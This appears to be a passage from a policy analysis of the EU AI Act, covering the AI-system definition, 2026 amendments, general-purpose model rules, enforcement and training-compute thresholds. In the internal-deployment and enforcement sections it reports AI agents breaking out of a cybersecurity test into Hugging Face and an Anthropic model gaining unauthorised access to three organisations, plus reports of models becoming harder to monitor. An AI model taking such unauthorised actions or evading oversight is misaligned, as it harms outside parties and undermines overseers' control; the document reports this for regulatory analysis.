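The act treats whoever changes the purpose as the new provider. The employer then takes on the duties of a provider, and the original firm must supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access. But the firm does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave the employer responsible, without that help, for a system it did not build and may not understand.

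Regulating a product by its intended purpose works least well when the product can be used for almost anything, so the EU eventually wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

### An average and a spam filter

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means. They divide the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment.

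A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's seems to meet every requirement of the definition except inference. It runs on a machine, has an objective and makes a prediction without a person's help, and a heating system could act on that prediction. The European Commission excludes it because a basic statistical rule is enough to achieve its performance. It would have been harder to exclude under the 2021 proposal, because taking an average is a statistical approach.

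The other program is a spam filter. People label thousands of emails as "spam" or "not spam", and the program learns which features separate the two groups, then uses them to classify new messages. This is supervised machine learning, a technique covered by recital 12, so the filter is an AI system. The risk tiers attach no specific duties to it.

The difference between the two programs looks smaller when the filter is very simple. Suppose that the word "prize" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 ordinary ones. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word has a 200 ÷ 210, or 95%, chance of being spam. A filter that uses only this word does little more than count, and the Commission would probably treat it like the average, whereas a filter that weighs ten thousand words is an AI system. The guidelines don't specify how many words a filter must use to become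 an AI system, and no sensible number exists.

Credit scoring is a harder case than spam filtering, and it matters more. Lenders have long used *logistic regression*, which combines facts about an applicant into a probability of repayment, with weights calculated from past loans. The European Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in a passage on systems that fall outside the definition. The passage could mean that regression itself is excluded, or only that programs which speed up such calculations are. The second reading seems better, because the examples that follow are a faster weather simulation and a satellite network that allocates bandwidth. A credit formula fitted to past loans is also learned from labelled examples, as the spam filter is. But a bank could reasonably argue for the first reading, and if it won, the high-risk rules would not apply to its formula.

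The same passage suggests that long use is a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". Long use is a poor guide to risk, since an old method can be as unfair to people as a new one. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, though these are half a century old. Elsewhere the guidelines refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them from the expert systems that count as AI.

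The European Commission and the OECD use nearly the same definition of an AI system but interpret it differently for chess programs. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by fixed rules. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of AI whose strength came from its reasoning about future moves. A program much like Deep Blue could therefore be an AI system under one interpretation and not the other. This somewhat weakens the trade argument, because regulators can adopt the same wording and still reach different results.

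The guidelines are still useful despite these problems. A company that sells a sales dashboard can be fairly confident that the product is outside the act if it only displays totals and trends. But the definition gives lenders much less certainty than its supporters promised.

### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, and the resulting amendments took effect in July 2026. They did not change the definition of an AI system. In Article 3, they rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions for company size. The larger changes concerned high-risk systems.

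The rules for the uses listed in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026.

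The delay also exempts some systems sold after the rules start. A high-risk system already on the market by then does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The amended act applies this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

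Under the new definition, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, a program that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component, but one that shortens waiting times is not, unless a malfunction could make the lift move with its doors open.

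Machinery moved to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the act's high-risk rules will not apply directly to a warehouse robot. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it must identify by August 2027 where existing safety law gives equal protection and the act's requirements can be limited.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register a listed system if they decide it is not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

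The amendments also brought back a list of techniques. A new Annex XIV divides AI into symbolic and expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as agents. The list is used to specify which kinds of AI an independent body is competent to assess, and does not affect what counts as an AI system.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Her judgment fits the list of high-risk uses, most of which will face the same requirements, but later. It fits machinery less well, since manufacturers will be subject to a different law. More detail on the boundaries may also follow, as the Commission issued new draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time (Paul,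 Weiss, *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, 2026).

One amendment regulates systems by more than their intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A test of intended purpose would cover an app sold for undressing people in photographs, but would miss an ordinary image generator that does the same when a user asks. The ban therefore also applies to a provider if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of the system's design and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions against it.

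## General-purpose AI models

Unlike the maker of a lift controller, the developer of a large language model often can't tell a regulator what its product is for, because customers use the same model to write code, mark essays and summarise medical notes. In 2021 the EU presidency proposed leaving such products almost entirely out of the AI Act. Two years later, governments and Parliament agreed on separate duties for the developers of *general-purpose AI models*, the trained components inside these products.

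### The case for regulating the model

The act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. If a developer offers a model for any lawful use, those rules don't apply until someone else gives it a high-risk purpose, and that person then has to meet them. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Anna Lenhart describes Claire Boine and David Rolnick's example of a schoolteacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. This could be a high-risk use, so the teacher or the school might count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks and document how it works. But the teacher has never seen the training data and can't retrain the model if it marks down students who are still learning the language.

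The developer can do both, and its work benefits everyone who uses the model. If a thousand companies build products on a model that reveals personal data from its training text, it is better for the developer to repair the model than for each company to work around the flaw. Some dangers also arise before anyone builds a product. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its abilities without the filters that a product adds, and no rule about the product's purpose would have required the developer to guard the parameters.

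Boine and Rolnick also see a problem with making the developer responsible for everything. The developer can't predict every high-risk setting in which people will use its model, and if it had to tune a separate model for each one, the models would no longer be general-purpose. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every grade the teacher gives, but a much weaker reason to excuse it from testing for general faults or telling other companies what the model does badly.

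### From an exemption to separate rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose systems. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote the first ones in November 2021. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) summarises the new Article 52a, under which general-purpose systems would not count as having an intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, whose examples include speech recognition, translation and question answering. The act would apply only when somebody combined such a system with a high-risk application.

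The exemption was consistent with a law that regulated systems by their intended purpose, but it left the last company in the chain with all the duties. After taking over the presidency, France dropped the exemption from its draft in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the new text deleted Article 52a and covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". This wording changed the test from what the provider intended to what a customer could do with the system. In the text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), France justified the change as a fair sharing of responsibilities and required developers to cooperate with the companies that built on their systems.

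EU governments adopted their joint position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4b of that position extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems, but only after the Commission had adapted the requirements in further legislation. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith.

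The drafts show that the Council started dealing with products with many purposes a year before ChatGPT, which Lenhart presents as the event that forced EU policymakers to do so. ChatGPT probably better explains Parliament's decision in June 2023 to write Article 28b for "foundation models". Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data, and register each model in an EU database. These duties would have applied whatever the model's eventual use, without waiting for the Commission.

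| Text | What it regulated | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | General-purpose systems, only once combined with a high-risk use | Nothing, unless they supplied that use |
| French presidency, May 2022 | General-purpose systems that may be used as high-risk systems | Meet some of the high-risk requirements and cooperate with later providers |
| Council, December 2022 | The same systems | Meet high-risk requirements adapted by the Commission, unless they had ruled out all high-risk uses |
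| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data and register the model |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Uses of AI, rather than models | Follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | General-purpose models, with a higher tier for systemic risk | Evaluate and document every model; manage systemic risks in the higher tier |
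| AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose models, with a higher tier for systemic risk | Document most models; evaluate models and manage systemic risks in the higher tier |

### Lobbying and the objection of November 2023

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. TIME magazine published the paper the following June. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that legal duties should fall on the companies that choose to put AI to risky uses, because those companies know the setting and the people affected.

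In April 2023, more than 50 experts and organisations, including the AI Now Institute, an American research group, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. They argued that faults enter during training, when only developers can deal with them, and that a standard disclaimer should not release developers from responsibility. Two months later, executives from more than 150 European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed a letter warning that Parliament's rules on foundation models would damage Europe's competitiveness.

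The dispute nearly stopped the law in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that risk comes from how people use AI. They also wanted to protect European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two young companies that lobbied against the rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

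Lenhart attributes the preference for self-regulation to the Council, but the Council's formal position still contained Article 4b, and its presidency was negotiating for binding duties. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that France, Germany and Italy did not support that approach days before the final talks. Their case about young companies was weaker than it looked, because only a few European companies trained large models. Many more built products on other companies' models, and under self-regulation they would have had to meet the high-risk rules without guaranteed help from the models' developers.

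The effect of the lobbying is unclear. As OpenAI had asked, the final act does not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. But Slovenia had proposed a wider exemption ten months before OpenAI sent its paper, so some governments were already inclined to exempt such systems.

### The December 2023 deal

Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, drafted a compromise. The draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), combined Parliament's focus on models with the three governments' interest in codes. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its models, and developers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. Developers could show that they complied by following an approved code of practice, but those that refused would have to prove it another way.

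Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December. The final act requires providers of all general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source and does not have systemic risk.

The final act changed several details of the Spanish draft. It requires model evaluations only in the higher tier, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to that tier. The duty to ensure that people can detect AI-generated content moved from model developers to system providers. The draft's definition of systemic risk mentioned national security and public health but not fundamental rights, which the final definition includes.

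### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model in one long sentence. Its main phrases do the following work.

- *"an AI model"*. The whole definition rests on this term, which the act leaves undefined.
- *"using self-supervision at scale"*. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word, without labels written by people. The act mentions this kind of training, on a large amount of data, only as an example. A model trained in another way can also qualify.
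- *"displays significant generality"*. The Spanish draft did not contain this phrase. It seems to demand breadth in what the model actually does, although it overlaps with the next phrase.
- *"capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"*. A model that attempts everything and fails at most of it does not qualify. A broadly capable model still qualifies if the developer sells it only for drafting contracts, because the test is what it can do.
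- *"regardless of the way the model is placed on the market"*. The developer can offer downloads or sell access over the internet without changing the result.
- *"can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications"*. This is the reason for having separate rules, since other companies depend on the model.

A final clause excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

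Tasks are hard to count. Translating French into English and French into German could count as one task or two, and writing poems, emails and contracts could count as one task or three. Another approach could be to test abilities directly. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Burden and others that assesses four groups of abilities, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning. This is closer to the definition, but someone has to choose the tests and the pass mark, and a developer can't run them before the model exists.

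### The July 2025 guidelines

The Commission chose a quicker method that combines a threshold of 10²³ FLOP with a test of what the model can generate. The consultation draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model with a billion parameters would have reached that lower threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training text, compared with 17 trillion for 10²³ FLOP.

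The higher threshold makes a difference for small models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' eight example models used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. All eight would have been above the draft threshold.

The Commission included the *modality test*, the requirement about the type of output, because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers image and video generators narrower, but flexible enough to include. A chess or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the required compute, fails the test because it generates neither language nor images or video from text.

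The legal definition takes priority over the compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so a narrow model above the threshold can be excluded and a broadly capable one below it included. In practice, though, a developer just below the threshold has little reason to volunteer that its model meets the definition, and the Commission would need another way to find out what the model can do.

Stan Adams, who wrote the entry on the guidelines in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, sees an advantage in keeping the number out of the law, because the Commission can change it without a new act. The drawback is that companies have less certainty. He also expects the guidance to stay slightly behind the leading developers, who do much of their research in private.

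### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often train an existing model further, for example on legal contracts. If the law treated every such company as the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would have to document models they had barely changed. But if it never did so, a company could rebuild a model almost completely and leave the legal duties with the original developer.

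Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if its own training takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for most general-purpose models and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for those with systemic risk.

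According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a model beyond the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. The company must document the additional training and data, but not the original developer's work. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

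This rule is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to change a model and not the effect of the change. A person can remove much of a model's safety training with a very small amount of further training, far below one third of the original compute. That can make the model more dangerous than a year of legal fine-tuning would, yet the person does not become a provider under the guidelines. A better approach would keep the compute rule for ordinary changes and add a separate test for changes that deliberately remove safeguards.

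### Where the model ends and the system begins

To apply the rule about modifiers, people must be able to tell a change to a model from a change to the system around it. The distinction between models and systems also affects who supervises a product. The 2023 negotiators gave supervision of models to a new AI Office inside the Commission and left most systems to national authorities. Many companies build a chatbot on their own model, and in April 2026 governments were still negotiating how to divide supervision of those systems, according to a Council of the EU paper (2026).

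*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) says that scientists may find it hard to know which set of rules applies to them, partly because the act's definition of an AI system is broad and does not match the terms researchers use. Sun and colleagues trace the confusion further back, to definitions that the OECD has changed over time.

In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. This fits an older kind of AI, such as a household robot in which a model predicts that food will rot in a closed fridge and another part decides whether to throw the food away. By 2024 the OECD called a model a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. This fits a language model, which does the predicting and much of the deciding. But the 2024 description also closely resembles the definition of an AI system, which "infers"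 from its input how to generate outputs.

Sun and colleagues propose limiting the definition of a model to its parameters and architecture. Under this definition, a company changes the model if it retrains the parameters, but changes only the system if it writes new instructions for a chatbot, gives it documents to search or replaces its output filter. Most everyday changes are easy to classify this way, which is a strong argument for the proposal.

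A clear definition of "model" does not settle every dispute. Sun and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. Regulators said it violated people's privacy, and Clearview replied that its recognition algorithm was separate from its database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues think differences in privacy law mainly explain these results, so a better definition would probably have changed little.

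### Models that stay inside the company

Besides the clause at the end of the definition, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This exclusion makes sense for most experiments, because a laboratory may train hundreds of small models and delete nearly all of them. Documenting each one for a regulator would be expensive and protect almost nobody.

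But a company can also make heavy use of a model it hasn't released. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls this "internal deployment" in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), meaning that only the company that built the model can use it. Apollo is especially concerned about models that do AI research on their own. Internal deployment became a much less hypothetical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

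An unreleased model can still fall under the act, because the guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists internal processes that are essential for a product or service supplied to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, if a company uses an unreleased model to check every message sent to its public chatbot, the chatbot depends on that model, and the company would find it hard to argue that the model is only for research.

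*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers four readings of Article 2 that could cover internal use, and examines the objections. One reading, summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, would cover companies that put a system "into service" for their own use in the EU. If an American laboratory's staff in Dublin use an internal coding assistant every day, the company has arguably put it into service there, even though no customer can buy it.

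Neither argument fits the Hugging Face case well. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which is a clear example of testing. The exclusion in Article 2 doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to leave their test environment.

The duties attached to released models may offer a better route. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as its sale and use. The Spanish draft had not mentioned development. Since OpenAI sells advanced models in the EU, the Commission can ask how safely it develops and tests them, and a break-in during testing is relevant evidence. These duties still do not cover a company that builds a very capable model but never sells anything in the EU.

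### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since then it has been able to investigate, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

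A separate regulation on procedure took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission obtain technical access to a model, appoint independent experts and open proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission used its powers for the first time that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission required leading developers to answer questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

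By October the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. Lawyers objected that the act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt about whether the act covers models that escape a test.

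In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject its scientific advisers had discussed at a special meeting on 9 October.

Asking questions is a reasonable way to start, since the Commission needs facts before it can order anything. Uuk describes an open letter, signed by researchers including Stuart Russell, that urges the Commission to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also points out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Staffing may be a constraint,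 since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Discrimination and "systemic risk"

Some scholars worry that the term "systemic risk" draws attention away from familiar harms. The act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Lenhart asks whether discrimination can meet that test, since simpler programs have discriminated for decades. A company could argue that a risk also found in a twenty-year-old credit formula is not specific to its newest model.

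That reading seems too narrow. An applicant rejected by one employer's biased program can apply elsewhere, but if most employers' programs run on the same model, she may face the same bias at every company. Older programs could not easily spread one fault so widely. The act's definition refers to harm, including harm to fundamental rights, that can spread at scale through the companies using a model. The European Commission also lists risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks.

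The code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025 gives the critics a better argument. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider threats to fundamental rights, but they decide whether a threat is systemic. A developer that thinks discrimination is mainly its customers' responsibility can therefore give it much less attention.

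The high-risk rules, along with equality and data protection law, were supposed to provide most of the protection against biased hiring tools. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, while the Commission can already fine a developer for poor security. This delay contributes more directly to the neglect of hiring bias than the phrase "systemic risk" does, and changing the phrase would not bring the rules into force any sooner.

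## Training compute as a threshold

Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute to identify the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties if they train a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission can fine developers of these models.

### The case for counting operations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for rules for "frontier AI", meaning broadly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A law can't use this definition directly, because some duties, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, have to start before training, when nobody can reliably tell whether the model will have dangerous abilities.

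A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it trains a model. Training an advanced model often takes tens of thousands of chips, and companies plan spending on that scale in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rest much of their defence of thresholds on this fact. They add that compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's data or designs. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $70 million and a 10²⁵ FLOP run about $7 million, so most universities and small companies would fall below either threshold.

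Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do slightly worse on a benchmark to stay under a limit and lose very little, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model.

Training compute is less closely connected with danger. More compute generally reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors generally mean more abilities, and more abilities generally mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", so they want to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A company that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the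 EU. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should ignore compute. For example, a biased hiring tool needs rules about hiring, whatever the size of its model.

The argument is persuasive because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. The advantage of outside checking is weaker in practice, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, found it unclear whether the AI Act lets authorities demand usage data from cloud companies. It suggests asking developers for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and training data, and investigating any model that performs suspiciously well for its declared compute.

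### The main thresholds

| Text | Date | Threshold | What it triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
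| California's SB 1047 | Passed in August 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, with lower figures for modified models | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion rule, on exports of chips and models | January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, for models whose parameters are not public | Licence to export the parameters | Rescinded in May 2025 |
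| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Published safety information and incident reports, with more for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The American order also set a threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second. This threshold applied to a cluster's owner even if nobody had used the cluster to train a model.

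### Where the numbers came from

In an appendix to a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as an example of a simple rule. They estimated that the compute for such a model would cost nearly $100 million or more. The 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote that none of the definitions they had considered seemed fully satisfying.

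Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number. The order was about "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that are useful for ordinary work but could also do serious harm. To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be usable in many contexts, and either perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All three closely match examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose remaining example, personalised disinformation, does not appear in the order.

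Because of the phrase about easy modification, a company could not take its chatbot outside the definition just by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

Companies could not apply this definition to a model that did not exist yet, a problem Anderljung and colleagues had described. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, no company had officially reported a model above that threshold by July 2024. The government would have heard about the next generation of models while companies were still planning them.

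The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American one. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably wanted to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. By July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it too. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading models of 2023, not only the later models that the American one was meant for.

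Neither number marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler say the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain. Even so, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a standard for additional scrutiny, and every American law in the table uses that threshold.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have placed heavier duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the whole model down and hire outside auditors. These duties would have applied only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, so that small companies would remain exempt as chips got cheaper.

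Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair description of a law that covers too little, but it supports adding rules for small models more than it supports leaving large ones without any.

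Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first screen for companies that deserve a closer look. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but imposes lighter duties. The heaviest of these apply only to companies that also meet a revenue test. This approach is close to Heim and Koessler's advice that a law should demand less when it relies on a cruder measure.

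### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a *dense* model, which means that all of its 405 billion parameters take part in processing every token. The formula C ≈ 6PD gives:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the American one. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the very long texts used in part of the training, gives about 4.1 × 10²⁵, which leads to the same classification.

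DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released five months later, has 671 billion parameters. But it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model's training compute, based on its active parameters, is a third of the EU's threshold. If all 671 billion parameters counted, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and EU law would presume that the model posed systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, which makes sense because the model doesn't use the others to process a given token.

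In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most measures, with less than a tenth of the compute. The EU's presumption covers only Llama, the weaker model in those tests. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so by its own decision or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone must first notice and assess the model, and the threshold was meant to avoid that work.

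### What goes into the total

The compute for the main training run is easy to identify, but developers also use compute to prepare data and improve the model afterwards. A recital of the EU AI Act includes the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, along with that used for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They also thought it impractical to remeasure the total for each of the many modified versions that other companies make. Erben and colleagues, writing a year later, would count all the compute that directly changes the finished model's parameters. They would exclude compute used for abandoned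 experiments and for generating synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, even though the recital mentions synthetic data.

Compute is even harder to count for combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The total could be 10²⁶ FLOP, because that much computation went into the parts, or 10²⁵, because joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. Erben and colleagues use the lower figure by default, but admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. Under American state law, the choice of figure could determine whether the developer has any duties.

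### Algorithmic progress

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* but published a long critique of compute thresholds a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her main reasons is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less compute.

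Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Supporters of regulating compute don't dispute the trend, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it describes.

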